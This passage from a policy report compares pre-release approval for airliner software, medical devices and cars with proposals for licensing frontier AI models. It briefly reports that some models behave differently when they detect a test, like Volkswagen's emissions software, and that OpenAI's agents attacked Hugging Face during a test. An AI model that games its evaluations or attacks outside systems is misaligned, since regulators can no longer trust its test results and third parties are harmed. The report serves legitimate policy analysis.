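| 510(k) clearance | Moderate risk, with a similar device already on the market | Whether the device is "substantially equivalent" to the earlier one | The decision and usually a summary by the manufacturer |
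| De Novo classification | Low or moderate risk, with no similar device | Whether general rules and special controls for this new type give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | The order and the FDA's summary of its reasons |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Whether this device's own evidence, usually including clinical trials, gives that assurance | The order and a summary of the safety and effectiveness data |

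A new program that looks for strokes on brain scans can be equivalent to its predecessor even if it uses a different method, as long as it has the same intended use, raises no different questions of safety, and performs at least as well. Once a device is classified through De Novo, a company can use it as the comparison in a 510(k) for a later product.

On all three routes, the company must wait until the regulator responds. A 510(k) applicant must submit its evidence at least 90 days before it plans to sell the device, but it does not automatically get permission when the 90 days end. If the FDA finds the evidence incomplete, it can ask for more and pause the review. The full application stays confidential, including most of the raw data and any source code the FDA requested.

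The FDA also keeps public databases of decisions, recalls and reports of harm, and a list of authorised devices that use AI. The list passed 1,200 entries in July 2025. Most of these devices analyse medical images, and the great majority were cleared through the 510(k) route. The FDA does not claim the list is complete.

### Updates that the FDA approves in advance

A change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission to the FDA. This rule is awkward for manufacturers that want to retrain their software several times a year. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and how they might affect patients. It can then release changes that fit the plan without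 a new submission.

The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices includes an example of software that monitors patients and warns staff when a patient becomes unstable. The plan might let the company retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detects at least 95 per cent (an invented figure) of real emergencies in a fixed set of test cases.

| Retrained version | Can the company release it under the plan? |
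|---|---|
| False alarms fall from 40 to 25 per cent of all alarms, and it detects 96 per cent of emergencies | Yes; the company records the results and updates the labelling |
| False alarms fall to 15 per cent, but it detects 93 per cent of emergencies | No; it fails a test that the company agreed to in advance |
| It detects 96 per cent of emergencies and can also predict them 15 minutes ahead, which the company wants to advertise | No; the prediction is a new claim outside the plan, so it needs a new submission |

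The second version might well be better for patients overall, because nurses who hear fewer false alarms may respond faster to real ones. But if the company makes that argument after seeing the results, it has to take it to the FDA and cannot release the update on its own authority. Among these three industries, this is the clearest case of a developer fixing its criterion before the test, with a regulator's agreement.

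### What recalls reveal about cleared devices

In 2011 Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen published a study in *Archives of Internal Medicine* of 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 in which the FDA had considered the defect potentially deadly or very harmful. Of the recalled devices, 80 had come through the 510(k) route and 21 through premarket approval, which is stricter. The FDA clears about 3,000 devices a year through 510(k) and gives a few dozen new devices premarket approval, so serious recalls were far more common per device under premarket approval. This is most likely because that route handles heart valves and defibrillators, where any fault is dangerous. Critics of the 510(k) route often cite the study's figures, but the figures alone are not enough to conclude that either route is too weak.

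In a 2023 study in *JAMA*, Kushal Kadakia and colleagues examined devices that had been subject to the most serious class of recall between 2017 and 2021. Of those with an identifiable comparison device, 44 per cent had relied on one with a serious recall of its own. Devices cleared on the basis of such a predecessor were about 6.4 times as likely to have a serious recall themselves. Some of that difference must come from the type of product, since risky kinds of device tend to have risky predecessors. Even so, a company can establish equivalence to a product that later turns out to be defective, and the FDA then learns little about safety from the comparison.

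Branden Lee and colleagues reported in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that 60 of the 950 AI-enabled medical devices authorised by November 2024 had been recalled at least once, with 182 recalls in total. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were more common among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation. Many recalls are minor, and a recall also shows that someone found the fault. But so many recalls in the first year suggest that testing before release missed problems that soon appeared in ordinary use.

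### Cars: certify it yourself or ask first

An American carmaker certifies that each vehicle meets the federal safety standards and attaches a label saying so. Unlike aviation regulators, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not have to approve a vehicle before it goes on sale. It buys some models and tests them, investigates complaints, and can order a recall if a vehicle has a safety defect. A manufacturer that finds such a defect has five working days to notify NHTSA and must repair the cars for free.

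The federal standards specify much about brakes, lights and airbags but contain no general test of software. Software such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes while the driver supervises, can therefore be released without passing one. After NHTSA had investigated Autopilot for more than two years, Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and sent them an update meant to keep drivers attentive. The update reached drivers quickly because Tesla could send it over the air, but no one outside the company had to agree first that it was adequate. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a second investigation into whether the update worked, citing 20 crashes of cars that had received it.

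In Europe, Japan and many other countries, a car manufacturer needs type approval under regulations agreed at the United Nations. It submits a representative vehicle and documents, a designated technical service tests them, and a national authority grants or refuses approval. Countries that apply the same regulation accept each other's approvals. The authority also checks that cars produced later match the approved type.

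An official test that a product can detect needs a second, unpredictable check, as the Volkswagen case shows. Volkswagen put software in about 11 million diesel cars worldwide that detected an official emissions test and reduced pollution only while it lasted. European authorities had approved the cars before sale, and so had the US Environmental Protection Agency, since emissions are an exception to American self-certification. In 2014, researchers measured the exhaust on the road and exposed the gap from the test results. The EU later gave the European Commission power to test cars already on sale and to fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

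Under either system, many carmakers use ISO 26262, a voluntary standard for electrical and electronic systems that can endanger people if they malfunction. They grade each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the harm could occur, and how easily the driver could prevent it. The highest grade, ASIL D, requires the most evidence. For that grade, the person who assesses safety must be independent of the department that developed the system, including its management, budget and release authority.

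The standard also specifies a "release for production", for which a named person signs a dated record. The record identifies the version and configuration and refers to the supporting documents, including a safety case. It contains roughly the minimum that an AI developer could publish, but the carmaker keeps it private.

### Security and software updates after sale

Two UN regulations extend type approval to the years after a car leaves the factory. In the EU they have covered all new cars since July 2024.

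UN Regulation 155 covers vehicle cybersecurity. An authority first assesses the manufacturer's system for finding and handling threats, and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. The manufacturer must then show that it has assessed and reduced the risks to each vehicle type. It must also monitor for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year.

UN Regulation 156 does the same for updates. The manufacturer needs a certified process for deciding whether an update affects anything the authority approved. New map colours would not, for example, but a change to the braking software might. If it does, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority before sending the update to customers. It must also keep records of which software is on which cars, tell owners about updates, and make sure a failed installation leaves the car in a safe state.

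The carmaker is the first to judge whether an update matters, just as an AI developer in California first decides whether a modification to its model is substantial. But in the carmaker's case, an authority has examined the procedure beforehand and can withdraw the carmaker's certificate. The procedure and the annual reports are not public. Owners can look up recalls, and buyers receive a certificate stating that the car matches an approved type.

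### Permission to drive without a driver

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a driverless car can also cause a crash when every part is working as designed, for instance by misjudging what a pedestrian will do. UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, covers this risk by requiring a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the car is acceptably safe. The developer must get an independent assessment of the argument and, after release, track indicators that would reveal a false assumption. The standard lists many topics that the argument must cover but does not set a required level of safety.

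One reason is that a pass mark would be very hard to verify by driving. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was no more deadly than American drivers. A company cannot drive that far before its first release, so permits come in stages.

California issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and deploying them to the public. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. Under rules adopted in 2018, a company applying for a deployment permit had to certify that it had tested its vehicles and was satisfied that they were safe for public roads. The state could refuse or withdraw a permit, but the company itself made the central claim that its vehicles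 were safe.

In August 2023 the commission let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. On 2 October another car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise at first disputed that it had withheld video of the dragging, but in November 2024 it admitted to filing a false report with NHTSA about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

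The permit let the state take the cars off the road within about three weeks, much faster than most recall investigations finish. But the state depended on Cruise to report accurately what had happened, as the FAA had depended on Boeing.

Waymo, another operator, has a more reassuring record. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, compared the crash rate of its driverless cars over 56.7 million miles with estimated rates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 85 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse. Such crashes are rare, so the 95 per cent interval was wide, from 39 to 99 per cent. Outsiders could check part of this work because NHTSA requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles and publishes much of the data, with some details redacted.

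Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the government a clearer standard. The transport secretary can authorise a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally, under principles that must aim for it to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. An authorised company remains responsible for how the vehicle drives. The act provides for a public register of authorisations and makes it a crime to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. When the government brought forward small commercial pilots in June 2025, it aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

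### The gates side by side

| Part of the gate | Airliner software, US | Medical device, US | Car, US | Car, UN type approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A new design or a change to an approved one | A new device, or a significant change outside an approved plan | Sale of a new vehicle | A new vehicle type, or a change that affects its approval |
| Evidence | All objectives for the software's level, plus tests of the aircraft | Comparison with an earlier device, or evidence about the device itself | Whatever the manufacturer needs to certify compliance | Official tests, documents and certified processes |
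| Criterion | Compliance with the safety rules | Substantial equivalence, or reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Compliance with federal standards and no safety defect | Compliance with each UN regulation |
| Decider | The FAA, partly through the manufacturer's staff | The FDA | The manufacturer | A national authority |
| Default when evidence is missing | No certificate | No sale | Sale | No approval |
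| Consequence of failure | Correction before approval; a directive or grounding afterwards | Refusal or more tests; a recall afterwards | Recall | Refusal; withdrawal or a recall afterwards |
| Public record | Certificate data sheets and directives | Decisions, summaries, recalls and reports of harm | Recalls, complaints and many investigation files | Recalls and a certificate for each car |
| Not public | Accomplishment Summary, code and test results | Full application and most raw data | Most internal tests and the release record | Approval file, threat analyses and annual reports |

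Aircraft software faces the strictest gate, but medical devices have a fuller public record. The public can learn that the FAA certified an aircraft, but not how its software met the 71 objectives. For a medical device, the public can often look up which earlier device the FDA compared it with and roughly how the new one performed. The FDA's databases made the recall studies possible. Nobody outside the FAA and the manufacturers could do similar research on certified aircraft software, because they could see records of accidents and directives but not the evidence behind each approval.

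The FDA does not routinely publish the 510(k) applications that it rejects or that companies withdraw, so researchers can count how many cleared devices later failed but not how many dangerous ones the review kept off the market.

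## Should AI models need approval before release, as aircraft and some medical devices do?

No American statute requires developers to get approval before releasing an AI model, but Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants Congress to pass one. In June 2026 he compared AI with "cars, airplanes, or drugs", which the economy needs but can kill many people if designed or operated badly. He said the government should be able to block a model that presents unacceptable risks, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block New*. Of his three examples, only airliners and drugs need approval from American regulators before sale. Carmakers certify their own cars.

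### Who wants a power to block releases

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on how fast AI can be used to improve AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. Amodei still calls a pause in development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

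Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that under Amodei's proposal, government agencies or licensed private bodies would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could then stop a training run or internal use as well as a release. They could also stop a model that passes a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety. A qualified agency would set those thresholds, and Amodei suggests no figures. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* notes with approval that states could pass stricter laws and that a company that complied could still be liable for harm.

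Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published a memo the same day. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, they want shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence and want developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. This resembles a release gate, but the proposal as reported doesn't name who would decide whether a developer may proceed. Altman had earlier told reporters that he was open to mandatory testing before release, but that the "right version matters a lot" (thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*).

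Sexton (2026) makes a more definite proposal in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way: a developer could not release a frontier model that failed its review. The reviewer could be CAISI, the federal centre that already runs voluntary tests of models, or a licensed private auditor, called an independent verification organisation. CAISI could easily use classified information, but agencies can be slow, and a president could misuse the power because CAISI is part of the executive branch. A private auditor might be faster and less exposed to politics, but the developers it reviews would pay it.

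In July, two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which relies on private auditors. An auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model. Sexton objects that nobody has to decide before launch whether the model should be released. The developer can release it if the auditor finds nothing or hasn't finished looking.

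Other proposals have the same default. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that requires a CAISI evaluation but gives CAISI no power to block a release, and lets the developer go ahead if CAISI misses a deadline. Under such a rule, a model could be released before its evaluation is complete if the agency has too few staff to finish on time.

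Support for regulation does not necessarily mean support for a veto over releases. Ya Libnan quotes Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, as seeing "no path forward without regulation", and reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a global pact to keep humans in control. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, say Hassabis has also proposed an industry body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, though they would prefer a new public agency. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says Amodei's proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

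### Who objects, and why

President Trump refused a slowdown after Amodei's first essay on the subject in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Trump's June order had already disclaimed any licensing power. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture. He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many businesses that build small custom models cannot.

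Amodei would exempt smaller companies. Carnegie Endowment (2025), an earlier proposal for regulating frontier developers, counted only five to ten of them in the US and estimated that their systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A $1 million audit would add about 0.3 per cent to the cost of a $300 million model, so the fee is unlikely to keep out a company that can afford to train a frontier model. Delay is a more serious threat to competition, because a start-up with one product would earn nothing during a three-month review, while an established rival could keep selling its older models.

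Safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. The exemption would leave that danger in place, but covering those models would burden the firms Sacks has in mind.

Developers of open models have a different complaint. In July, Nvidia organised an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed a few days later, but Anthropic, which has never published a model's weights, did not. *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) accuses the company of opposing a ban while supporting rules that would remove what makes such models good. Whatever Anthropic intends, the worry has a basis, because nobody could lawfully publish weights if a law required every developer to be able to withdraw its model after an incident.

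Civil libertarians worry that regulators could threaten free speech. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, writes for the libertarian Cato Institute that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but would still build free-speech protections into any scheme for licensing them.

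Those protections could conflict with a good release gate. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court held that a film censor must go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof, and may hold up a film only briefly in the meantime. A release gate instead requires the developer to produce the evidence before it can release the model. If courts applied the film rule to model weights, a regulator that hadn't finished testing a model would probably have to let the developer publish it.

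*AI as Normal Technology* rejects drastic restrictions on broader grounds. It argues that people can keep control of AI as they have of other technologies, that society should become more resilient to harm, and that measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. The case against requiring approval is strongest where defenders can repair the damage, as with many software flaws. It is weaker for an engineered pathogen, where resilience might require years of further work on vaccines and ventilation.

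thezvi doubts the plan for the opposite reason. He supports compulsory assessments, but thinks a reluctant company could satisfy them on paper, and he points out that Anthropic already writes one framework for the law and another for its own use.

### What counts as a failure, and how likely is it?

Aircraft engineers know what each component is for, so they can base the amount of evidence they require on how serious its failure would be. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, so there is no complete list of the ways it could fail.

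A regulator could avoid much of this difficulty by starting from the harm. It could ask only whether a model gives a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon or can break into well-defended systems, not whether it works properly as a tutor or a programmer. Amodei's four areas of testing take this approach. A regulator could also limit approval to stated conditions. In the safety case for a driverless car, the developer argues that the car is safe on certain streets and in certain weather. An AI developer could similarly seek approval for a hosted model with particular tools and safeguards, and apply again before giving it control of laboratory equipment. These limits would hold only while the developer controlled access to the model.

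Even when the harm is defined, there is no accepted way to convert a model's test score into a probability of that harm. Suppose a model gives usable help to half the people who ask it about a certain weapon. The expected number of extra attacks a year is the number of people who attempt one, times one half, times the increase in their chance of success from that help. One expert might assume 10 people and an increase of 0.1 percentage points, which gives 0.005 attacks a year. Another might assume 200 people and 2 percentage points, which gives 2. These estimates differ by a factor of 400, and adding test questions wouldn't narrow the gap.

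Defenders of approval can fairly reply that aviation doesn't measure the failure rate of its software either, and relies on the objectives in DO-178C instead. But an objective such as tracing each piece of code to a written requirement makes sense only for software that people wrote to a specification, and nobody can trace a model's weights to requirements. Aviation also had decades of flights to show that its process worked, at least until the 737 MAX crashes.

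The FDA's comparison of a new device with an earlier one doesn't require an absolute probability of harm, and AI developers already make a similar argument when they say a new model is no more dangerous than the last. This kind of comparison works for small improvements, but it is little help in judging the first model with a new and dangerous ability, which is the one a regulator would most want to stop.

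### When the test doesn't match the product

Some models behave differently when they detect a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. Measurements on the road revealed the difference in the cars, and regulators could similarly examine samples of a model's ordinary use, with customers' details removed.

Staged permits would provide such samples before general release. An AI developer could offer a model first to partners and then to paying customers, much as driverless-car companies in California move from supervised tests to public service. But a trial can miss rare failures. If partners held 10 million conversations without a serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10 million at 95 per cent confidence, even if their use was typical. At that rate, a service with a billion conversations a month could have as many as 300 serious failures a month.

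The approved product may also be out of date within weeks. The best available solution is a change control plan like those the FDA approves for medical devices. The hypothetical developer from the first section could get permission in advance to replace its classifier, as long as the whole product still gave usable help with no more than 2 of 200 dangerous requests. The testers would need fresh requests each time, or the developer would gradually learn to pass the old ones. Such a plan could not cover a new generation of model, because nobody can list its abilities beforehand.

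Frequent releases would also put pressure on reviewers. If five developers each released a major model every two months, a regulator would have 30 to review in a year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs roughly $1 million at minimum. At that price, the 30 reviews would cost $30 million. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and wants it raised to at least $100 million.

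### Before release and beyond recall

Requiring approval only at the point of sale would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test. Older industries also regulate testing. California requires a permit to test a driverless car on public roads, and a company needs the FDA's permission to study a risky new medical device in patients. Amodei's proposal similarly includes assessments when a company starts to train a frontier model or use one internally.

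Requiring approval before internal use would be difficult in practice because outsiders cannot see a model on a company's own servers the way they can see a car on the road. A regulator would need evaluators inside the company or reliable records of computing use to know that internal use had begun. The requirement would also have to exclude routine experiments, since developers train many small models that are never used outside research.

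No regulator can recall published weights the way the FAA can ground an aircraft. A developer can offer hosted access for some months before publishing the weights, but it cannot undo publication, so it matters what the delay achieves.

### When does withholding a model's weights help?

An example with invented numbers shows how the cases differ. Suppose publishing a model's weights brings 10 units of benefit a month. It also causes 30 units of harm a month until defenders have fixed the weaknesses the model can exploit, and 5 units a month afterwards. Defenders need six months to fix them. The table shows the totals for the first year.

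| What happens | Benefit | Harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes at once | 120 | 210 | −90 |
| It waits six months while defenders prepare, and nobody else publishes an equivalent | 60 | 30 | +30 |
| It waits six months, but defenders start work only when the weights appear | 60 | 180 | −120 |
| It waits six months, but someone else publishes an equivalent after one month | 110 | 180 | −70 |
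| It waits six months, but an equivalent is already public | 120 | 210 | −90 |

Waiting helps in the second row because defenders use the time. In the third row they don't, so the six bad months still come, only later, and the public loses six months in which benefits would have exceeded harm. The developer's restraint gains 120 units over publishing at once if no equivalent appears, 20 if one appears after a month, and zero if one is already public.

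These results depend on the assumption that benefits and harms can be added together and stay constant within each period. They also depend on the substitute being equally capable and equally easy to misuse, everyone switching to it immediately, and defenders working at the same speed whoever publishes. A further assumption is that withholding the model doesn't affect when the substitute appears, although in practice rivals may learn from published weights and catch up sooner. The totals also treat a small chance of an irreversible disaster like a steady stream of minor damage, which may understate the value of waiting.

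Hosted access strengthens the case for waiting. If it provided 6 units of benefit and caused 2 units of harm a month, the net result in the second row would rise from 30 to 54. Sexton's proposal to give defenders of critical infrastructure access first would also make the outcome in that row more likely, since they could start work before the weights were public.

A regulator deciding whether a developer may publish a model's weights would therefore need to estimate how soon an equivalent model will be available, including from abroad. An American approval requirement would not bind a developer in China, where the filing rules do not clearly cover the publication of weights. The power to withhold is most useful when a model is well ahead of every open alternative, and an order to withhold should expire or come up for review when that lead disappears. The regulator shouldn't rely only on developers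 for the estimate, because a developer that wants to publish has a reason to predict that a rival is about to publish an equivalent.

### What a law could require now

Several parts of the older systems would work for AI without any advance in measurement. Others depend on tests that do not exist.

| Element | Existing practice | Could a law require it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewers | For the most dangerous car systems, assessors outside the developing department's management and budget | Yes, preferably with someone other than the developer choosing and paying them |
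| Configuration control | FAA inspectors confirm the software version before an official test | Yes, for weights, system prompts, classifiers and tools; hosted services also need later checks |
| Signed release summary | A named person signs a carmaker's release for production | Yes |
| Public decision summary | The FDA publishes its reasons for approving many devices | Yes, without details that would help attackers |
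| Withdrawal after an incident | California suspended Cruise's driverless permits | Yes for hosted models; no for published weights |
| Advance approval of changes | The FDA's change control plans | Partly: for changes to safeguards with an agreed test, not for new abilities |
| A numerical limit on catastrophic risk | Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours | No, because nobody can show that a model meets it |
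| A finding that a model is safe | An aircraft's type certificate | No, because tests can reveal a danger but cannot rule it out |

The last row does not rule out giving a regulator the power to block a release, because showing that a model is dangerous is much easier than showing that it is safe. If independent testers watch a model break into a fully protected system, and the developer's safeguards fail to stop the testers from getting the same result again, the regulator has grounds to refuse release without estimating any probability. It should also check whether models already on the market can do the same, as Anthropic found they could in the Fable 5 case.

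A regulator could also refuse a release when evidence is missing or when the model fails a criterion that the developer set before the test. These grounds are clear enough for a court to review, which would address some of Londono's concern about unlimited power. A developer could still choose an easy criterion. Publishing the criteria would show the regulator and rival companies which developer had the loosest one, but only a minimum set by the regulator would solve thezvi's problem. For most dangers, that minimum would have to rest on expert judgement.

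Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warned that research on AI risk could easily take decades to mature. He recommended that companies adopt rough rules early and revise them often, as they do with their products. Congress could apply that advice by setting the procedure in statute and letting an agency update the tests and minimum criteria. Congress would also have to decide what happens if the agency runs out of time. Automatic release at the deadline would reward developers for submitting their evidence late, while an unlimited wait would let officials block a release without ever having to justify it. A short extension, with published reasons and a right of appeal, would avoid both problems, provided the agency had enough staff to finish the work.
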